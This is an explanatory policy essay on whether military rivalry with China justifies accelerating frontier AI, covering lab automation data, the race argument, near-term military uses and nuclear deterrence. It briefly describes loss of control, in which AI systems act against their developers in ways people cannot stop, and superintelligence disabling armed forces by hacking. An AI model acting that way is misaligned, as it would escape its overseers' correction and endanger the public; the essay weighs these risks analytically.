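# Does military competition with China justify speeding up frontier AI before human-level systems exist?

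## The question and the argument for speed

Many American officials, technology executives and commentators argue that the United States must develop advanced AI faster, or at least not slow down, because China would otherwise gain a military advantage. This argument affects how much public money goes into AI, which safety rules governments write, and whether Washington and Beijing try to agree on limits. Nobody has yet built an AI system that can do nearly everything a skilled office worker, engineer or scientist can do, and the dispute is over how fast to move toward building one and how much danger to accept in the process.

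### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a program that a company trains on huge quantities of text, images and computer code. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike software built for one job, such as guiding a missile or reading an X-ray. A handful of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chips and data centres that train and run the models are called compute. Compute matters to the military argument because it is physical, so a government can count it and try to keep it from a rival, whereas employees can take ideas with them when they leave.

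Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, sometimes within a single document. When a commission of the US Congress proposed a national AGI project in 2024, it defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description sets a higher standard, closer to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

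Official usage has recently made the meaning of "superintelligence" even less clear. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The website that carries the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a notice about a presidential interview, lists "Lead the World in SI" among the administration's top priorities. An American official who speaks of superintelligence may therefore mean either a machine that outthinks every general or the chatbots that agencies already use.

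### How near human-level AI stands

As of December 2026, AI models have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. They still fall short of human-level AI. Some of the best evidence of this comes from the laboratories, which have a strong incentive to automate whatever work they can.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's AI agents, models that use software tools to work through multi-step jobs, finished research tasks without anyone stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of that rise may come from researchers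 learning which jobs to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed during the period. Success also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

The researchers say the agents lack judgment about what to try. The staff OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. That model was one of the company's main models of 2026. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a mass of raw data. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

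Figures from Anthropic support the same conclusion. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to test this. Gains on clearly defined tasks also may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

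These numbers matter here because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. If this takes hold, a gap of a few months between two countries could become a large gap in capability. OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company may miss that target, but the people who set it can see the unreleased models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took the prospect seriously enough to call at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

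### A short history of the argument

The best-known statement of the case is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner held that superintelligence would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and that China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than America while stealing American algorithms. The essays argue partly for haste, which is what readers often remember, but Aschenbrenner valued a lead largely because it would give a country time to pause. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems were under control, which it could not do with a lead of only two months. His most urgent demand was for better security at American laboratories.

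The argument for speed reached Congress in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The commission advises lawmakers on the security implications of trade with China. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States race to acquire it.

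The Trump administration then made the race official policy. Its July 2025 plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", had three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the plan treated AI dominance as a foundation of national security. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said the country "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

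The sharpest public clash came in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. A day later a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 26 September he ruled out "putting on brakes", and he also rejected working with China on the technology because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

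Three days after that, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, listed its main terms as internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the audit findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the terms listed limits how fast a company may build.

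### Four policies under one slogan

People who agree that America must "win the race" often want different things. The phrase covers at least four policies, and an argument for one may not support another.

Speeding up means making frontier capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would, through more money, fewer safety checks or direct state effort. The commission's Manhattan Project is the clearest example. The White House plan also qualifies, at least in part. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reports that the plan directed agencies to remove regulations that might impede the speed of AI development. Such deregulation speeds up development only to the extent that the rules were slowing it.

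Not slowing down is a more modest policy that lets companies set their own pace. Most of what politicians said in September 2026 supports only this policy. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" but warned that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. Trump also spoke of keeping a lead the country already had. Among commentators, Leavy (2026) defended the same position in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, partly for reasons that have little to do with weapons. Leavy argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) on which the rest of the world builds, and that China is already ahead in open-weight models.

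The United States can also lengthen its lead by denying China chips. A lead is the number of months between the dates at which two countries reach the same capability, so delaying China increases it just as speeding up American development does. Suppose the United States would reach some capability in January 2029 and China in January 2030. Bringing the American date forward by six months gives a lead of 18 months, if the Chinese date doesn't change. Pushing the Chinese date back by six months gives the same lead without reducing the time American developers have for testing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei has long supported those restrictions and now also wants frontier development to slow down, and the two positions are consistent.

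Faster adoption means that the armed forces take less time to buy existing AI, test it, connect it to military data and train people to use it. If an armed force takes three years to bring a model into service, cutting that to 18 months gives it the model a year and a half sooner, which is three times the gain from a six-month speed-up at the frontier. The White House plan, "Winning the Race", called for faster military adoption and tighter enforcement of chip controls as well as deregulation, so someone can endorse large parts of it without wanting frontier AI to arrive sooner.

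### The argument in five premises

The case for speeding up, rather than following one of the other three policies, is clearest as a set of premises. Few of its supporters state it this way, though Aschenbrenner comes close.

1. A lead in AI gives a large military advantage. On Aschenbrenner's view the advantage would be great enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. A weaker version would do, but being months ahead has to matter, over and above having the technology at all.
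2. China is in the race and close enough to win it. That is a claim about intentions as well as abilities. Aschenbrenner himself wrote of a Chinese effort that would begin in earnest "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI.
3. American speed widens the lead, or at least preserves it. The premise fails if China picks up most of the American gain by copying, by theft, or by trying harder in response.
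4. The gain outweighs the added danger. The gravest danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer stop. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the companies as building a mind at or above human level "without understanding what it wants".
5. No dependable mutual restraint is available. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would fear that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. Coxon expected the opposite: Chinese developers face the same problem, so a mutual slowdown "should be easy".

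The conclusion depends on all five premises. The United States has no reason to hurry if a lead brings little military advantage, or if China is not trying to get there first or is too far behind to do so. If speed helps both countries equally, human-level AI arrives sooner but the gap stays the same. Even if the rivalry is real, the argument fails if the risk of catastrophe outweighs the value of winning. It also fails if a workable agreement is possible, because that would provide the same security with less risk.

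An argument that depends on five premises is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). At 90% each, the figure is 59%. These numbers are only a rough guide because the premises are not really independent. More powerful AI would bring both a larger military advantage and a stronger temptation to break a treaty, so the first and last premises tend to be true or false together. Simple multiplication then underestimates the chance that all five are true.

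Other premises are in tension. Trump rejected both slowing down and cooperating on the grounds that America leads "by a lot". But a large lead makes it less likely that China is close enough to win, and by Aschenbrenner's reasoning it would allow the United States some caution. A supporter of speed can answer that the lead exists only because American companies have moved fast, and would shrink if they stopped doing so. That may well be right, but it is an argument against slowing down. Justifying speeding up also requires evidence that going faster would increase the lead, and that the increase would be worth the risks.

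The other policies depend on weaker assumptions. Refusing to slow down requires only that slowing down would do more harm by shrinking the American lead than good by improving safety. Denying China chips does not depend on how fast American developers move. Faster military adoption requires only that existing models be useful to armed forces, regardless of who reaches human-level AI first.

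## Military uses of AI below human level

The case for speed assumes that a lead in AI brings a large military advantage. Supporters often have superintelligence in mind, but an armed force can only use the models that exist. Until human-level AI arrives, the case rests on the more modest assumption that the United States would gain real strength from having a model some months before China has an equal one. In August 2026, American experts put the gap at about six months or less, according to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. The military value of a six-month lead depends heavily on what the model is used for.

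### Finding and using software flaws

Large programs contain flaws that let outsiders make them do things their makers never intended. An attacker has to find such a flaw, write code that exploits it, and usually chain several flaws together, such as one to get into a web browser and another to get from the browser to the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find and chain flaws on its own, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

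That work was defensive, but attackers look for the same flaws. By August the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, was testing Mythos for both purposes. ChinaTechNews reported that the agency was looking for weak points in American military networks and in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It was still testing whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks, so any claim about how much Mythos would help in attacking a well-defended military target remains a forecast.

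Chinese hackers penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Jen Easterly, a former director of the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argues that AI adds speed and scale to existing threats.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about malware that changes its own methods as defenders respond. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview came out, he said that most of the pieces needed for such malware existed, but that models were not yet good enough at software engineering.

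### Drones and swarms

Most of the evidence on drones comes from Ukraine, where their effects have not depended on having the newest general-purpose AI model. Scharre described tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, mostly controlled remotely by human pilots and not cooperating with one another. They still help to keep the front static, because neither side can mass troops for an assault without the other seeing it. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

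Drones in a swarm would share what they see and divide up the work without a person steering each one. Scharre thinks the largest change would be in command. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, and software might not have that limit. But Scharre expects the shift to take several decades. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. That is still some way short of having a swarm that works under fire, where an enemy may jam the radio link between a drone and the data centre that runs its model.

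The Pentagon's spending plans also suggest that the smartest available model is not the main thing it lacks. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a request for $53.6 billion for "drone dominance". Of that, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems and strengthen the industry that makes them, $14.4 billion would go to defending against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion would pay for a supply network. The software and control links that let drones work together would get $4.5 billion, about 8%.

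A study group at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, similarly found in *Out of Ammo* (2026) that the war with Iran had used up so many American munitions that the United States could no longer count on deterring an attack on Taiwan. The group wanted large numbers of cheap, "good enough" drones and sensors within two years. Advancing frontier AI by six months would do little to relieve the munitions shortage, which is a problem of manufacturing and contracting.

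### Targeting and intelligence

Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more data than analysts can review. AI software can search this data and flag what might be a missile launcher. An analyst then checks the finding, a commander decides whether to strike, and planners match the target to a weapon. Military officers call this sequence a kill chain, and AI can shorten several of its steps without taking the decision away from people.

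American forces use the Maven Smart System for part of this work. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has made generative models (the kind behind chatbots) available through Maven and other military platforms. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Kiplinger's *Warfare Revolution* describes a planning tool that gives a soldier several options, answers questions about each, and provides a summary on request. A commander gives final approval.

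The more dramatic uses are still goals. In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced one project to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He wanted first demonstrations within six months, but troops may not have systems they can rely on until long after that.

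Some intelligence problems are also hard to solve with better models. Scharre's example is VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s for estimating the likelihood of a surprise American attack. KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they sent in bad ones, and the system ran on bogus data. A modern model would have a similar problem, because there is hardly any data on the run-up to a surprise nuclear attack and no good way to check whether a 70% estimate of the likelihood of attack is right.

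### Logistics and planning

Armed forces already use AI for logistics planning and maintenance, according to Medill on the Hill's *Data and decisions* (2026). A typical task is predicting which engine parts will fail so that spares are in place beforehand. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, is meant to give about three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models for routine staff work. Planning tools that cover the whole supply system are further off; the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists them as a research priority.

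Model quality is often a minor constraint here. Software that predicts breakdowns, for example, needs maintenance records it can read. In January 2026 Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over catalogues of its data, which a May 2021 memorandum had already required it to keep. The Pentagon was still trying to find out what data it had, even though AI models had improved enormously since 2021.

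### Weeks or decades

The main dispute about near-term military AI is how quickly an armed force can turn a better model into better operations. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that when a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field the ability "in weeks, not years". It cited the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing military equipment has shrunk to weeks.

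Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding studies diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use. He has examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, meaning ones with uses across a whole economy, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, drone swarms are the wrong place to look for signs of an AI revolution in war.

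Ding also thinks Anthropic misreads Ukraine, because accounts of AI's role in drones there greatly exaggerate it. The comparison with Ukraine is also weak because engineers there who update a drone every few weeks already have the drones and the pilots, and they learn almost immediately how the last version fared against the enemy. A peacetime force has to build most of this first.

The two sides also disagree about how well China could put AI to military use. Amodei argued in January 2025 that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Ding instead sees a Chinese "diffusion deficit". For example, China has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. That comparison alone is limited evidence about military use, since Beijing can give orders to its army that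 it can't give to every small business. Ding has more direct evidence in a forthcoming paper, which finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military.

A reader commenting on Ding's article objected that it barely covers the possibility that AI might improve massively in a short time. AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, which electricity could not. It can write the code that connects a model to an old database, clean up the data, draft the paperwork for a security review and teach people to use the result. If so, the adoption lag should shrink as models improve, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to its length.

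Ding concedes that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if recursive self-improvement takes hold, but doubts that it would remove the delay. He cites an OpenAI project in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and the engineers' main job became designing the conditions in which the agents worked. If three people at an AI company had to reorganise their work that much, an army will need time to adapt too. But the example also gives some support to the opposite view, because the engineers did build the product without hand-written code.

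The strength of this rejoinder depends on how much of the delay is technical work. In a hypothetical case, a force needs 36 months to bring a model into full service, with 12 spent writing and connecting software and 24 spent on approvals, contracts, budgets and training. If AI makes the technical part ten times as fast, the total falls to about 25 months (1.2 + 24). That is a useful saving, but the process still takes more than two years. Getting down to weeks would also require officials, commanders and Congress to change how they handle the other 24 months. Hegseth has tried to make some of these changes by setting up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. His strategy states openly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

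### A contest of adoption

Scharre, who works in defence policy, reaches much the same conclusion as Ding. He told Rodriguez that both countries will have roughly the same AI, with American laboratories perhaps six to 12 months ahead. But he estimates that the US military is "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. He said a one-year advantage therefore "means nothing", and what matters is which military learns to use the technology well.

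Scharre also denies that the two countries are in an arms race, a term scholars reserve for rivals driving each other's military spending abnormally high. He cited a Bloomberg estimate, fair at the time, that AI took about 1% of the US defence budget. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the Pentagon asked for 1.3% of its 2026 budget for AI and autonomy together, mostly for drones.

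The request for 2027 is much larger. The department asked for $58.5 billion for AI, a figure that the trade publication MeriTalk says also covers joint command and control. It also requested $53.6 billion for drone dominance and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The share therefore depends on which of these categories one counts.

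| Request | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, AI and autonomy | $13.4bn | 1.3% of $1.01tn |
| 2026, the same without aerial drones | $4.0bn | 0.4% of $1.01tn |
| 2027, AI and joint command and control | $58.5bn | 4.0% of $1.45tn |
| 2027, the same without the one-time AI infrastructure fund | $12.5bn | 1.1% of the $1.1tn in annual funds |
| 2027, AI plus drones and other autonomous systems | $132.7bn | 9.2% of $1.45tn |

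The jump from 1% to 4% comes almost entirely from $46 billion for government-owned AI computing. The administration put that money in a separate $350 billion package, which Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

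Senators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their annual defence bill. Judging by the highlights in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, munitions contracts, missile defence and F-35 fighters account for about $56 billion of that. This would leave at most $13 billion for everything else, including AI computing. If the final budget looks like the Senate's, AI's share will probably be between 1% and a little over 2%, close to Scharre's figure.

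AI's small share of the budget does not prove that it matters little to the Pentagon, because private companies pay for most frontier research and software costs less than aircraft carriers. Officials' statements about their own institutions are better evidence of slow adoption. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained of slow purchasing of new technology and noted that the administration had committed only half of an earlier round of one-time money almost a year after Congress approved it.

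Some delays have probably shrunk since Scharre spoke. Hegseth's January strategy calls for putting the latest models into service within 30 days of public release, which may be achievable for a chatbot on an office computer. But five months later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump was still ordering agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Even staff who get the newest model still have to work out how to fight differently with it, which Scharre thinks matters most.

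### What a faster frontier would add

Scharre's conclusion is incomplete because, if both armed forces take five years to adopt a new model, a one-year lead at the frontier still becomes a one-year lead in the field five years later. The date a model reaches the troops is the date it first exists plus the adoption delay, so each country's delay matters as much as how soon its laboratories build the model.

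Suppose American developers reach some capability in January 2028 and Chinese developers reach it in July 2028. If the American military takes five years to adopt it, American forces have it in January 2033. If China's military takes only four years, Chinese forces have it in July 2032, six months before the Americans. If China takes seven years, as a large diffusion deficit might suggest, its forces have it in July 2035, 30 months after the Americans, and 24 of those months come from faster American adoption. Speeding up American development by six months would move the American date to July 2032, while cutting the American adoption delay from five years to two would move it to January 2030.

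That calculation favors speed because it assumes that every new model passes through the system at the same rate. A military may instead be able to absorb only a limited amount of change each year, in which case usable AI sits unused and a better model adds to the backlog. The half-spent funds and overdue data catalogues fit this explanation better. If it is right, getting frontier models sooner adds almost nothing to military power over the next few years, while better data, quicker approvals and more drones add a good deal. Very capable AI might remove the limit by doing the integration itself, but that would require systems well beyond today's, so how soon they arrive becomes crucial.

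Cyber operations are the hardest case for this view because the model itself is nearly the whole weapon, so using it doesn't require mass production or large-scale retraining of troops. The NSA was testing Mythos within four months of its release. At the time, other parts of the Pentagon were trying to remove Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove the products by 1 September, but about a month later it said they didn't have to do so immediately. One recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would resemble "unilateral disarmament".

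Six months of sole access to such a model could be very valuable. An attacker could collect flaws that nobody else knows about and use some of them to plant hidden access in foreign networks. That access might survive after the other side gets a similar model. A defender could find the same flaws first and fix them. Anthropic warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this warning has "some validity", because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a laboratory to share what it finds with the state, though it is unclear whom the rules cover.

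Defenders, however, also face the adoption problem, which attackers mostly avoid. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can send a repair to its users quickly, but the operator of a water plant or a weapons system may have to find out which software it runs, test the repair and shut equipment down to install it. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and points out that Mythos found many of Mozilla's systems already fairly well protected. But Mozilla is a software company with its own security engineers, and many water utilities have nobody comparable.

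Speeding up therefore has both benefits and drawbacks, even in cyber operations. If American developers build a stronger hacking model six months earlier and China still follows six months behind them, American utilities have six months less to prepare for Chinese attacks that use such a model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave its chosen partners time to repair their software before such models became common. That kind of head start depends on how far the United States is ahead of China, not on when the model arrives.

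## Decisive military advantage from human-level AI

None of the military uses described so far would let the United States dictate terms to a country with nuclear weapons. Many people who favor speeding up AI development expect human-level AI to be followed within a few years by systems that would. If they are right, a short lead could settle the balance of power permanently, and slow adoption by armed forces would matter much less than it does today.

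### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". In practice, a state has it when it can impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Pimpale's test in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* is that the state must be able to disable every rival nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

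Ordinary military superiority can be enormous and still fail that test. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't got it to give up its nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls the two situations "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance.

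Economic dominance may not give a country a decisive military advantage either. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes a lead in AI that compounds until the rival can no longer restore the balance. The leader would have vast resources for building weapons. But a country 100 times richer than its rival may still have no defence against the rival's missiles.

Human-level AI would probably not be decisive by itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, points out that it might mainly strengthen the country that spread it best through its economy, even if another country built it first. Hopes and fears of a decisive advantage therefore rest mostly on superintelligence, with human-level AI as the way to develop it.

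### Aschenbrenner's route

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects human-level AI to take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. Billions of AI scientists and engineers would then work on weapons, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Once AI had solved robotics, factories could run without workers and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, enough to supply millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leading country could then disarm a nuclear rival. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, mouse-sized drones would sabotage its nuclear forces, and interceptors would stop any missiles it still launched.

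Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate this kind of superiority. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and night sights. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

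Whether a lead in AI could give a country a decisive military advantage depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose weapons technology advances by ten years in each calendar year. A country that starts two years before its rival makes 20 years of progress while the rival makes two, so it is 18 years ahead when the rival's own acceleration begins. That is close to the technological gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month head start would put the country only four and a half years ahead. For six months to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to run at 41 times its normal pace. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough if AI improves itself very quickly, partly because the first superintelligences might disable existing armed forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons.

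The comparison is also weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition wanted only to drive it out of Kuwait. In an essay for Convergence Analysis, a research group, Mateusz lists Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan as countries where the United States, before or after the Gulf War, failed to install the government it wanted, although it was stronger than its opponents by every measure.

### Limits on experiments and factories

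The pace of progress Aschenbrenner predicts has some expert support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. However, these experts did not necessarily know about building military hardware such as submarines.

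Fearon expects weapons development to be harder to speed up than work done entirely on computers. AI has done best on well-defined problems such as chess and protein folding. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and suppliers, and military adoption adds further delays. For a sense of the delays, Sytsma estimates two and a half to six and a half years for a chip factory and 15 months to five and a half years for a data centre.

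Aschenbrenner argues that robots will build factories, which will build more robots. How much this helps the leading country depends on how often automated industry doubles in size during its lead. If it doubles every year, a one-year head start gives the leader twice its rival's capacity. To have 1,000 times as much, the leader would need ten doublings in that year, or one about every five weeks. Growth of tens of percent a year is far slower than that. A country with a short lead therefore has to rely more on better weapons than on overwhelming numbers of them.

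Slow construction is also a problem for the country under threat. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and the first of the new Columbia-class submarines, formally under construction since 2020, won't be finished until 2031. If a rival's AI found a way around those forces, the United States might not be able to replace them in time.

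### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate with devastating force. An attacker could try to destroy those weapons, cut leaders off from them, or shoot down the missiles. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed each possibility in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, 2026).

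Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, where seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, and underwater drones could extend the search. But the searcher would need enormous numbers of drones and sensors, some of them in waters the other side patrols. A defender can also jam the signals or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cited research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

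Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because armed forces already use it to search satellite images, and photographs from military parades can help train the software. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving faster. In most unclassified modelling, the attacker bombards the whole area around a launcher with nuclear warheads. AI would shrink that area, but disarming China would still mean detonating many nuclear weapons there.

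Missile defence has to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy put the cost of a system that might stop North Korea's small arsenal at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Aschenbrenner cites the interception of 99% of some 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel, but defending a continent against nuclear missiles is much harder, and one warhead that gets through can destroy a city. A country that doubted its missiles would get through could also deliver bombs another way. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles.

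Hacking the command system is the most plausible route, and the one outsiders know least about. Better cyber operations might blind early-warning systems or delay orders. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and a government can prepare for losing contact with its forces, as Britain does by having its submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister. As LawAI points out, the weapons themselves can use technology familiar to engineers in the 1950s, so a hacker may find little in them to attack.

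All of this has to succeed at once. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. For a 99% chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each. Assuming independence is pessimistic for the attacker, since a breakthrough that locates one submarine may well locate them all. But nobody can rehearse the attack, so nobody can check the estimate. Lalwani asked whether a president would simply believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

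*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that shows how much a state's decision to attack depends on its confidence that the strike will disarm its rival. A state that weighs only expected gains and losses attacks when the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the loss from the attack itself. If D is 100 and I is 1, a 60% chance of success requires a prize worth about 68, or two-thirds of the damage from nuclear retaliation. At 99%, the prize need be worth only about 2. The paper then assumes, but doesn't show, that the first country to reach human-level AI is safe from any second strike.

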